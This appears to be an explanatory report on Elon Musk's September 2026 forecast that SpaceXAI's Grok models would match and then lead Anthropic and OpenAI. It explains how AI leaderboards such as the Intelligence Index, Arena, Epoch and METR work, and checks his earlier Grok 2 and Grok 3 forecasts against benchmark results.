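# Musk's September 2026 forecast that SpaceX will lead in AI, and the record of his earlier Grok forecasts

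## Musk's AI company and how a lead in AI is measured

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, also controls the AI developer that makes the Grok models. On 24 September 2026 he wrote that SpaceX could match Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in two to three months and, if its progress kept accelerating, take first place in about six. He has made similar forecasts for successive versions of Grok since 2024, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison depends on what it means for one AI lab to be ahead of another. Several organisations publish measures of this, and their results often differ.

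### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with a staff of 12, including himself, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI lab DeepMind. He told listeners that its purpose was to understand the universe and that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board a few years later. In March 2023, he had signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development.

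xAI later bought X, Musk's social network. Then on 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, on terms it did not disclose. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'*, described the deal as a step towards a very large stock market listing, which followed in June. The AI unit took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July. On 4 October Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". He gave no date for the change, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*. So xAI and SpaceXAI are one organisation at different dates, and when Musk writes "SpaceX" in a post about models, he means this unit.

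Its main rivals are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, including GPT-6. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Claude Fable, which Musk called "Fable" in his September posts. Google makes Gemini.

### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines each model's results into a single score called the Intelligence Index. The current version is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). In one of the most heavily weighted tests, the model works in a simulated business project with thousands of files and must produce finished documents. In another, it must make 132 changes to open-source software, and graders judge whether the person who maintains the code would accept them. A third consists of 3,000 factual questions, and part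 of the score depends on not making up an answer when the model doesn't know one.

Much of this work has no answer key, so other AI models grade it. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the business projects. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce any bias they have towards their own model families. Any such bias that remains can't favour Grok, because no Grok model is on the panel. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice.

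The Index covers mainly text, and mainly English. Artificial Analysis reports speech and other languages separately, along with price and speed.

The bigger problem in checking a forecast is that the index keeps changing. Artificial Analysis released version 4 in January 2026 and version 5 on 27 October, with several revisions in between. Two of those came three days apart in September, which Artificial Analysis explained by saying that the best models were improving so quickly and that private tests are harder to game. In August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63. In late October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58, a lower score because the tests had become harder.

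The gaps between models also change between versions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, the gap between the best model overall and the best one with downloadable weights grew from 3 points to 12. A lab that looks nearly level on one version can therefore be well behind on the next, even if the models have barely changed. With version 5, the firm also started a separate Progress Index, which puts models from different dates on one continuous scale. That index is the more sensible measure for a forecast that spans several versions.

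### LMArena

LMArena, since renamed Arena, measures which AI models' answers people prefer. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one before seeing which is which. The site began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and had more than five million monthly users by the time it changed its name.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests, turns these votes into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. It assigns each AI model a strength. If two models have strengths a and b, the chance that the first wins a vote is a / (a + b), so a model three times as strong as its opponent should win three votes out of four. The method can also account for other features, and Arena uses this to control for style, according to its *FAQ*. But it can't correct voters' mistakes, and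 a person who asks a hard question often doesn't know which of two fluent answers is correct.

Labs can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. They may submit several variants, see the scores in private, and release whichever they prefer. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of several will, on average, be too high. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* partly addresses this by requiring at least 1,000 votes for a rating and treating a rating from before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in afterwards.

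Critics have said that the arrangement favours big labs. Arena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that in 2025 it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere, a smaller company, two to three times as many as it had for labs like xAI or OpenAI. This is a decent answer to the charge of favouritism, but it does little about the selection problem, which exists even if every lab is treated the same.

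Arena has separate boards for text, web development, search, images, video and more, rather than a single ranking. One board is for agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. A new model joins the boards at different times. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Grok 4.7 as joining the web development board on 22 September 2026, the agent board on 24 September and the text board on 25 September. Grok 4.7 was not yet on the text board on the day of Musk's forecast.

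### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI collects results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, and combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Different models have taken different tests, so Epoch estimates how hard each test is from the models that have taken several. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and a good score on it counts for more.

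In the mathematics, each model has an ability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope k. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that scores shoot up over a narrow range of ability, after which the test stops telling good models apart. Epoch estimates all of these values together. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting an older Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When new results come in, the scores of old models can move a little too.

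A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to appear, so a new release may be missing at first. Specialised models can score low even if they are very good at their speciality. Some of the data comes from the developers themselves, who have an incentive to publish favourable results. Epoch offsets this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Neither helps much if a lab has tuned its model for well-known benchmarks, which Epoch acknowledges can make some models look more capable than they are.

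Epoch AI's data also indicates how long a lead lasts. GPT-4 was first for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead Epoch AI found, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads are usually short, so a company could take first place and lose it within weeks. Whether a forecast proves correct can therefore depend on whether the forecaster meant "first at some point before the date" or "first on the date".

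### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the horizon and b determines how sharply success falls off.

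A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would, so the two hours isn't how long the model works. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it succeeded every time on a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

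The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Models can still do poorly at work that needs judgment. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

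In January 2026 one of the method's main authors wrote, in a note for METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, says that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's work is therefore strong evidence of how quickly the field is moving but weaker evidence of which of two similar models is better.

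A more basic limitation for judging Grok is that METR doesn't measure every model. It warns readers not to treat its list as complete, and in mid-2026 it named Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a figure. It also said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Longer tasks came only with the 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

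### Different leaders on the same day

The four measures are unlikely to always agree, because they test different skills, weight them differently, and don't cover the same models on a given date. For example, Grok 4.6 entered Arena's text board on 12 August 2026 and its agent board on 27 August, so for two weeks Arena ranked it for chat but not for agent tasks.

Different models can lead on different parts of the same measure, so a lab can often find some ranking that puts its own model first. On 12 August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Index overall, but Qwen3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the top score on one of the Index's component tests, a simulation of customer service at a bank.

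A lab can also lead in something other than capability. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Claude Opus 5 as the most intelligent model, Mercury 2 as the fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the quickest to start answering, and Devstral 2 as among the cheapest, at no charge. Speed and low prices benefit customers, but they aren't evidence that a lab makes the most capable model. Neither is the number of users, since people choose chatbots for many reasons. Computing power, which SpaceX has a great deal of, may help a lab build a better model later, but it doesn't count in a ranking of how capable current models are.

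### Models the public cannot use

A lab's best model is often unreleased, and outsiders know little about such models. Arena lists only models that are publicly available or about to be, and Epoch AI has no test results of its own for models that a company uses only internally. METR sometimes learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared non-public information, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

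The model with the highest score is sometimes unavailable to customers. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the Index, 60, but customers could not use it. The best model available to them was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, according to Artificial Analysis.

Musk can see what SpaceXAI has in training, but not what Anthropic and OpenAI have. If he says his company "has" a model as good as theirs, he may be comparing an unreleased model with their latest released ones, and outsiders can't check. They can only compare released models, and must otherwise rely on each company's claims. This comparison is imperfect because a lab whose released models match its competitors' may still be behind on unreleased ones.

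### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast such as "Our next model will be the best in the world by Christmas" gives a date but doesn't say how "best" will be measured, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Some forecasts also carry a condition, such as "if we keep improving at this rate". If the condition fails, the forecast lapses and counts neither for nor against the forecaster. If nobody can measure the condition, the forecaster can excuse a wrong forecast by claiming the condition wasn't met.

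A resolution rule closes these gaps by setting the measure, threshold and deadline for judging a forecast true or false. If Musk named a measure, the rule uses it. If he didn't, the fairest substitute is the set of public measures in use at the time, applied only to released models. If he gave a range of dates, the deadline is the later end of the range. If he predicted only a release, the forecast is judged by whether that release happened by the deadline.

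Each forecast whose deadline has passed then has one of four outcomes:

- **Met on time:** the claim held by the deadline, on the measure he named or, if he named none, on the public measures generally.
- **Met late:** the claim came true in the same sense, but after the deadline.
- **Met on some measures only:** at least one relevant measure bears the claim out and at least one other contradicts it.
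- **Not met:** the model never appeared, or it appeared and fell short on every relevant measure.

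## The September 2026 forecast

Musk made the forecast in two posts on X within 37 minutes of each other. The second was his reply to a user who had told him, after the first, that his company had already lost. The full exchange is therefore a better guide to what he meant than either post alone.

### The exchange on X

In the first of two posts, at 15:54 UTC on Thursday 24 September, Musk wrote that he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX would have a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months. Grok 4.7 had come out three days earlier. Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) links to both posts. The times come from the posts' ID numbers, which on X encode when a post was created.

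*马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of what followed. A user replied that it was over for SpaceXAI because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better in two to three months.

Musk answered at 16:31 that SpaceX would keep accelerating. He wrote that its AI effort was only three years old, compared with six years for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI, and that SpaceX would reach "pole position" in about six months if its "second derivative" stayed strong.

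The first derivative of a quantity is how fast it changes, and the second derivative is how fast that rate changes. For a car's position, these are velocity and acceleration. Musk's condition was therefore that SpaceX's progress must keep getting faster, not just continue.

In September 2026, Musk forecast that SpaceX would have a model level with Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months and, if the acceleration continued, would take first place in about six months.

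Musk had compared the companies' ages before. In May 2026 Peter Diamandis, executive chairman of the XPrize foundation, wrote that Musk needed to control the best hardware rather than run the best AI model. Musk replied that he would never give up on making xAI the best, and told critics to see where things stood in three years, according to IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'*. By September he was using the same argument to support his forecast that SpaceX would lead in six months. A company that starts later and gets close to the front has improved faster on average than the companies ahead of it, but that doesn't show it is still speeding up. A newcomer can also learn from what others have already worked out, and this gets harder as it nears the front.

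He also wrote that once a model is far more intelligent than a type of task requires, extra intelligence is useless, just as nobody needs a brain like Newton's in a toaster. This is an odd thing to add to a forecast about having the best model. If Grok were still behind in March, Musk could cite the remark and reply that Grok was intelligent enough for most work.

His last point was that "Hardware is hard". He wrote that putting huge amounts of computing power into service quickly is very difficult, and that SpaceX had already shown it could do this and would only get better. He had said much the same in August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a listed company, after it had spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in a single quarter. He said then that having rocket scientists build data centers was like the Yankees playing a children's baseball team (Sataua (2026), in *Elon Musk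 says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*). InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026) cites figures from Barron's that put SpaceX's AI computing capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, with 10 gigawatts planned for 2027. Computing power is the closest Musk comes in the exchange to giving a reason why the acceleration should continue.

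### The setting

That evening Musk was due at a White House state dinner with President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The guest list also included Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Talks on AI were to follow in Washington the next day.

Earlier in the month, Musk and Altman had both backed a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI development needed to slow down. Trump wanted the opposite and described AI as a race against China. Musk therefore supported a slowdown in the same month that he forecast his own company would speed up. These positions can be consistent, since someone can want every lab to slow down and still intend to win as long as none of them does. But if the labs did agree to slow down, SpaceX's acceleration would presumably weaken and the prediction that it would take first place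 would no longer apply.

### How the press reported it

Most of the headlines were less precise than the articles. Forbes Italia's headline, which translates as "SpaceX can get to the top of AI in six months", is in quotation marks, as if Musk had written it, but it omits his condition and changes his "will" to "can". The article gives the condition in full.

The Russian-language *SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable* (Jin, 2026) changed more. According to its headline, SpaceX is going to release a model on the level of GPT-6 and Claude Fable in two to three months and lead the market in six. This merges two forecasts into one timetable and omits the condition. It also changes having a model to releasing one, and pole position to market leadership, which could mean sales. The article restores the condition in a weaker form, requiring only that SpaceX keep up its current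 pace of progress, which would be a second derivative of zero.

InternetUA's headline says Musk named the dates when such a model will come out, though the article's first paragraph explains that this is his own forecast, not a confirmed launch date. 凤凰网's headline kept the condition but left out the part about parity. Readers who remember only the headlines may judge Musk on a promise he didn't make.

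The articles were fairly sceptical. InternetUA pointed out that Grok still trailed the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on some benchmarks, and that nothing was known about the future model's features or test results. Forbes Italia recalled that Musk had repeatedly predicted fully driverless Teslas in the 2010s, and had said in 2011 that a person could reach Mars within a decade. Those misses are some evidence of his optimism, but his forecasts about Grok are a much closer precedent, because cars and rockets are quite different from language models.

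On 24 November, two months after the posts, Ehsan (2026) published an article headlined *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*.

### The two deadlines

Musk's range of two to three months for parity, counted from 24 September 2026, runs from 24 November to 24 December. The later date is the deadline for that part of the forecast, and on 6 December it was still 18 days away.

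Six months from the same date is 24 March 2027. Musk wrote "about" six months, so missing by a week should not count as a failure. An extra month, to 24 April, seems the most that "about" allows.

Musk was also more guarded about catching up than about taking the lead, though taking the lead is harder. "Cautiously optimistic" means that he thought catching up more likely than not, perhaps a 60 to 80% chance. If so, one miss in December would be only weak evidence against his judgment, but repeated misses on similar forecasts would be much stronger evidence. He didn't hedge the first-place part in the same way. In both the Italian and the Chinese versions, SpaceX *will* take the lead if the condition holds.

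### Whether "have" means "release"

The translations of Musk's post suggest he meant that SpaceX would have the model, not that it would release it. The Italian verb means "to have at one's disposal", and the Chinese one means "to own", with "develop" added in brackets. Jin's article and InternetUA's say that SpaceX will create the model, and only the headlines say that it will be released.

Musk had also drawn this distinction himself in July, when he conceded that Anthropic was ahead of everyone else. "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable," he wrote, referring to Anthropic's best models. He added that Anthropic would soon have Mythos 2 "ready" (Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026)). He used "released" for models the public could judge and "ready" for one it could not yet see. In September he did not write that SpaceX would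 release a model.

On this reading, the parity part could come true on 24 December without anyone outside SpaceX knowing. Test results would help outsiders judge, and they can exist for a model that customers can't use, as they did for Claude Fable 5 in June. If SpaceX published nothing by the deadline and then released a strong model in January, it would be reasonable to believe the model had existed in December. If no such model appeared for months, Musk's word alone shouldn't count.

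### Which Fable and which GPT-6

Anthropic and OpenAI keep improving their models, so matching the September versions is much easier than matching the December versions. Musk didn't specify in his post which he meant, but it is fairly clear from the exchange.

The user who replied assumed that the target was fixed and objected that SpaceX would reach it only after its rivals had moved on. If Musk had meant the models its rivals would have in December, the obvious answer would have been that he had already taken their progress into account. Instead, he did not dispute the objection and made a new forecast, with a later date, for overtaking them. The parity part of the forecast therefore makes most sense as a claim about Fable and GPT-6 as they were on 24 September. That claim is modest, since SpaceX could meet it while still two or three months behind its rivals.

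He also wrote of Fable *or* GPT-6. Taken literally, drawing level with the weaker of the two is enough.

Rivals' unreleased models also complicate the forecast. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) judged that the frontier labs still held "pole position", the phrase Musk would use six weeks later, and noted that they had stronger models waiting, including some they considered too sensitive to release. Of the two comebacks, the portfolio manager John Belton told Axios, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." Unreleased models hardly affect the parity part of the forecast, because Musk named its targets, but they matter much more for first place, which has no named target.

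### What "pole position" measures

In motor racing, pole position is the front place on the starting grid, which goes to the fastest driver in qualifying. The driver who has it often loses the race. Musk probably just meant first place, but it's unclear in what.

SpaceX could choose a measure that suits it, such as computing power or speed. The toaster remark hints at this, and InternetUA inferred from it that SpaceXAI might focus on speed, scale and complex tasks as well as test results. Ehsan says Musk measures success in AI by revenue per GPU (the chips that run AI models), and suggests that by this measure SpaceX's smartest move may be to help its rivals win. SpaceX could then lead by that measure even if its own models stayed behind.

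The September exchange reads more naturally as being about who has the best model. The opening post was about the level of a model, and the user's reply was about who would have a better one. Musk's July post supports this reading. In it, he called Anthropic the leader in AI because nobody else had released a model as good. By that standard, the leader is the company with the best released model, which outsiders can check.

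### How to check the condition

Musk didn't define a "strong" second derivative, so outsiders have to look for it in the models that SpaceX releases.

Two models are not enough. They give a speed, and a change in speed takes at least three measurements. If Grok's best scores at three equally spaced dates are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its progress has accelerated when

(x₃ − x₂) − (x₂ − x₁) = x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁

is greater than zero. Errors build up quickly in this sum. If each score has an independent error of one point, the typical error in the result is √6, or about 2.4 points, so a small acceleration would be impossible to tell from noise.

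Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. If Grok's time horizon, as METR would measure it, went from one hour to two and then to four, progress would be accelerating in hours, because the second gain is twice the first, but steady in doublings, at one per period. Musk didn't say which scale he meant, and a forecaster who can choose the scale afterwards can nearly always find some acceleration.

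SpaceX's release schedule is easier to check, since anyone can count releases. In June, Musk wrote that the company would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of 2026 (钛媒体's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*). But the number of releases doesn't show how much each model improves on the last, and one release a month is a constant pace, so the schedule can at best indicate whether development is going to plan.

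The condition has limited use as an excuse. It concerns only SpaceX's own progress, so if SpaceX keeps accelerating and its rivals accelerate even more, the condition holds and the forecast is wrong. The test of the condition also has to be independent of the result. The forecast could never fail if SpaceX's not being first in March were taken as proof that its second derivative had weakened.

### Strict and lenient rules

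Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, made a forecast in August that is easier to judge than Musk's because he named a measure, a rank and a month. Webull reported that he expected Grok to reach the top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard by January, helped by versions 4.7 and 5.0. The result could still be disputed, because "by January" may or may not include January itself, and Artificial Analysis has changed its index since August.

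Musk's forecast needs more definition. The general measures in the rules below are the Intelligence Index, Arena's text board and the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the scores for each taken from a single version or date. METR's time horizon also counts if METR has measured the models in question. Speed, price, revenue and computing power don't count.

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
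| **Parity part** | By 24 December 2026, customers can use a Grok model that matches the newest Fable and the newest GPT-6 models on most general measures. | By 24 December 2026, SpaceXAI has published results for a finished model, released or not. Outside tests then or later put it level with the September version of either Fable or GPT-6 on at least one general measure. |
| **First-place part** | On 24 March 2027, a released Grok model is alone in first place on most general measures. | At some point between the forecast and 24 April 2027, a released Grok model is first or joint first on at least one general measure. |
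| **The condition** | It holds unless SpaceXAI announces before the deadline that its progress has slowed. | It fails if Grok gains less on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index in the six months after the forecast than in the six months before. |

Musk's wording on parity is closer to the lenient rule. He wrote "have" and "or", and the exchange suggests he meant the September models. But that rule is too generous in accepting parity on a single measure. A model "at the level of" another should be about as good in general, so most of the general measures should show parity. The best-supported reading is that SpaceX must demonstrably have, by 24 December, a model roughly as good overall as either Fable or GPT-6 was in September. A public release would be the simplest proof. Without one, SpaceX would have to let outsiders test the model.

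The wording of the first-place part is closer to the strict rule, except on timing. Only one driver can have pole position, so neither a tie nor a lead on one leaderboard while other companies lead on others would count. But Musk wrote that SpaceX would *reach* pole position, not hold it on a given day, so he would be right even if Grok took a clear lead in February and lost it two weeks later.

The lenient test is the better one for the condition, despite the noise, because anyone can apply it using published scores, without SpaceX's help. The condition matters only if Grok falls short of first place. If Grok took first place without speeding up, the condition would technically have failed, but it would be unreasonable to hold that against Musk.

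## The 2024 forecasts for Grok 2 and Grok 3

Musk made his first two forecasts of this kind in 2024, the year after he launched xAI. In March he wrote that Grok 2 should beat existing AI "on all metrics", and in July he forecast that an AI due in December would be the most powerful "by every metric". Both claims are far stronger than anything he wrote in September 2026. They are also easier to refute, because another model only has to do better on one test.

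### Grok 2

Musk wrote on 29 March 2024 that Grok 2, then in training, "should exceed current AI on all metrics" (Lokmat Times, *AI chatbot 'Grok 2' now in training, will exceed all expectations*, 2024). He gave no release date in the post, but xAI had scheduled the release for May. In July Musk postponed it to August, according to The Decoder (2024).

xAI was starting from well behind. Its newest model in March was Grok-1.5, which The Decoder judged unable to keep up with the best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Grok-1.5 scored 35.9%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4%.

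Grok 2 came out in beta on 13 August. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) compared it with six rival models on eight tests. Three of the rivals (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were from the generation current when Musk wrote his post, and the other three were newer.

| Test | Grok 2 | Best of the three March rivals | Best of all six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.0% | 50.4% (Claude 3 Opus) | 59.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
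| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.5% | 86.5% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 88.7% (GPT-4o) |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 75.5% | 69.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 76.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.1% | 72.6% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 76.6% (GPT-4o) |
| HumanEval (coding) | 88.4% | 87.1% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 92.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 66.1% | 63.1% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 69.1% (GPT-4o) |
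| MathVista (maths with images) | 69.0% | 63.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 67.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 93.6% | 93.1% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 95.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Whether the forecast was right depends on what "current" meant. Grok 2 was first on all eight tests when compared with the models available in March, though only by half a point on DocVQA, but it was first on just one when compared with those available in August.

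The votes on LMArena, the public ranking of anonymous answers, fit the same pattern. An early version of Grok 2, which xAI had entered under the code name "sus-column-r", took third place after about 12,000 votes and second place in coding. Maginative quotes the site's own announcement, which described the model as matching GPT-4o. Beebom's *Elon Musk's Grok-2 Beta Launched; Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* lists the models above it: two versions of GPT-4o and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these came out after March. (Beebom's headline is wrong, at least about ChatGPT and Gemini.)

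"Current AI", in a post from March, most naturally means the AI of March, and on that reading the forecast came true about three months late. The evidence is a bit thin because xAI chose the eight tests and reported its own scores, but voters on LMArena had no such stake in the result. Musk's readers probably wanted to know whether Grok 2 would be the best model when they could use it. It wasn't, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all improved their models in the meantime. The user who told Musk in September 2026 that his rivals would soon have something better was describing much the same problem.

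### The Memphis cluster and the December forecast

On 22 July 2024 Musk announced that xAI's new computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, had started work. It was to have 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chips most labs then wanted for training. Until then, xAI had been leasing 24,000 H100s. In a follow-up post he called the cluster "a significant advantage" in training "the world's most powerful AI by every metric", which he forecast for December. Data Center Dynamics quotes both posts.

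Strictly, this post is about how useful the cluster would be, and Musk makes the forecast only in passing. VentureBeat took it as a statement of xAI's goal. But Musk had already promised Grok 3 for the end of the year, so it is reasonable to combine the two posts and hold him to the forecast that Grok 3 would exist and be the best model in the world by 31 December 2024.

Musk also announced the cluster early. When he first said it was live, Data Center Dynamics noted that it wasn't clear how much of it was running. About six weeks later, on 2 September, he wrote that the xAI team had brought the 100,000-chip cluster, by then named Colossus, online "this weekend". In the same post, he said it had taken 122 days to build and predicted that it would double to 200,000 chips within a few months, but he did not repeat the December forecast for Grok 3.

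Of everything Musk forecast for xAI in 2024, the hardware came closest to his dates. Fortune (2024) called the pace of construction "blistering", given that xAI had selected the Memphis site only in June. Counting back 122 days puts the start at the beginning of May, so some of the work must have begun before the choice of site became public. The doubling also seems to have happened roughly on schedule, since xAI was writing of "our 200,000 GPU cluster" by February 2025.

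The December date was possible but assumed that nearly everything would go well. Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok 3 reasoning model* puts the training effort at 200 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. On 100,000 chips, that is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks without a break. Starting in early September, xAI could have finished the main training run around the end of November. That left a month for the remaining work, such as teaching the model to follow instructions and testing it.

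### The launch of Grok 3

xAI did not release Grok 3 in December. Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025) reports that on 13 February 2025 Musk told a conference in Dubai that Grok 3 was outperforming everything released so far, was at times "scary smart", and would be out in a matter of weeks. xAI launched it by livestream four days later, on Monday 17 February, which was sooner than he had just forecast but 48 days late counted from 31 December.

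Even then, xAI described the models as still in training. It opened them first to paying subscribers of X and promised developers access in the following weeks. Epoch AI dates the release to 9 April.

At launch, the Grok account called Grok 3 the "world's smartest AI" in a post that Wccftech reproduces. xAI had three kinds of evidence for this.

The best evidence for Grok 3 came from LMArena, where an early version, code-named "chocolate", scored 1402 and ranked first in every category. It led the next model by about 20 points, which on LMArena's scale means winning about 53% of the votes between the two. A visitor comparing a handful of answers would hardly have noticed the difference. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* that Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had also led every category a few weeks earlier.

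xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) compares Grok 3 with Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For this comparison, Grok 3 ran without "reasoning", the mode in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. It led on seven of the eight tests, in some cases by a lot. On GPQA it scored 75.4%, and the best rival scored 65.0%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Gemini 2.0 scored 44.3% and Grok 3 scored 43.6%. The difference is tiny, but Musk had written "every metric", and Grok 3 came second on this one in xAI's own table.

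xAI also claimed that the scale of training was unprecedented, with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". That appears to be a slip or an exaggeration. Neowin reports the factor of ten as a comparison with Grok 2, which was not the state of the art. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Go Grok Yourself* made the same correction and estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or three times the figure for GPT-4o. The estimate fits Neowin's GPU-hours: an H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that, which over 200 million hours comes to 2.9 × 10²⁶.

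The third kind of evidence, the scores with reasoning switched on, started an argument.

### The dispute over the charts

The argument was mostly about AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Its 30 problems had come out only days before the launch, so a model could hardly have seen them in training. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking simple.

Two common ways to score a model on such a test are pass@1 and cons@64. With pass@1, the model gets one attempt at each problem. With cons@64 ("cons" is short for "consensus"), it makes 64 attempts at each problem, and its most frequent answer is scored.

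The second method usually gives a much higher score. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and otherwise scatters its mistakes. With a single attempt, it scores 40% on average. With 64 attempts, the right answer is the most frequent about 98% of the time. Voting can lower the score when a model favours one wrong answer, because that answer will almost always win, but mistakes tend to scatter on problems with many possible wrong answers.

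xAI reported 93.3% for Grok 3 on AIME 2025, which is 28 problems out of 30, and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. These were scores from 64 attempts. In the same chart stood OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" setting, with a score of about 86.6% from single attempts. An OpenAI employee objected on X that the two kinds of score were not comparable. Data Phoenix went through the figures, and the order reverses once each model has one attempt:

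| Model | 64 attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.8% | 82% |
| o3-mini (high) | no score given | 86.6% |

Grok 3 falls from first to last of the three, and the small model beats the big one. Grok 3's lead also disappears on GPQA. *Grok 3 Scales Up* (2025) reports 85% for Grok 3 with reasoning and 80% for o3-mini. But Google DeepMind, in a later table for its Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists Grok 3's single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores separately, as 80.2% and 84.6%. Grok 3 and o3-mini were about level with one attempt each.

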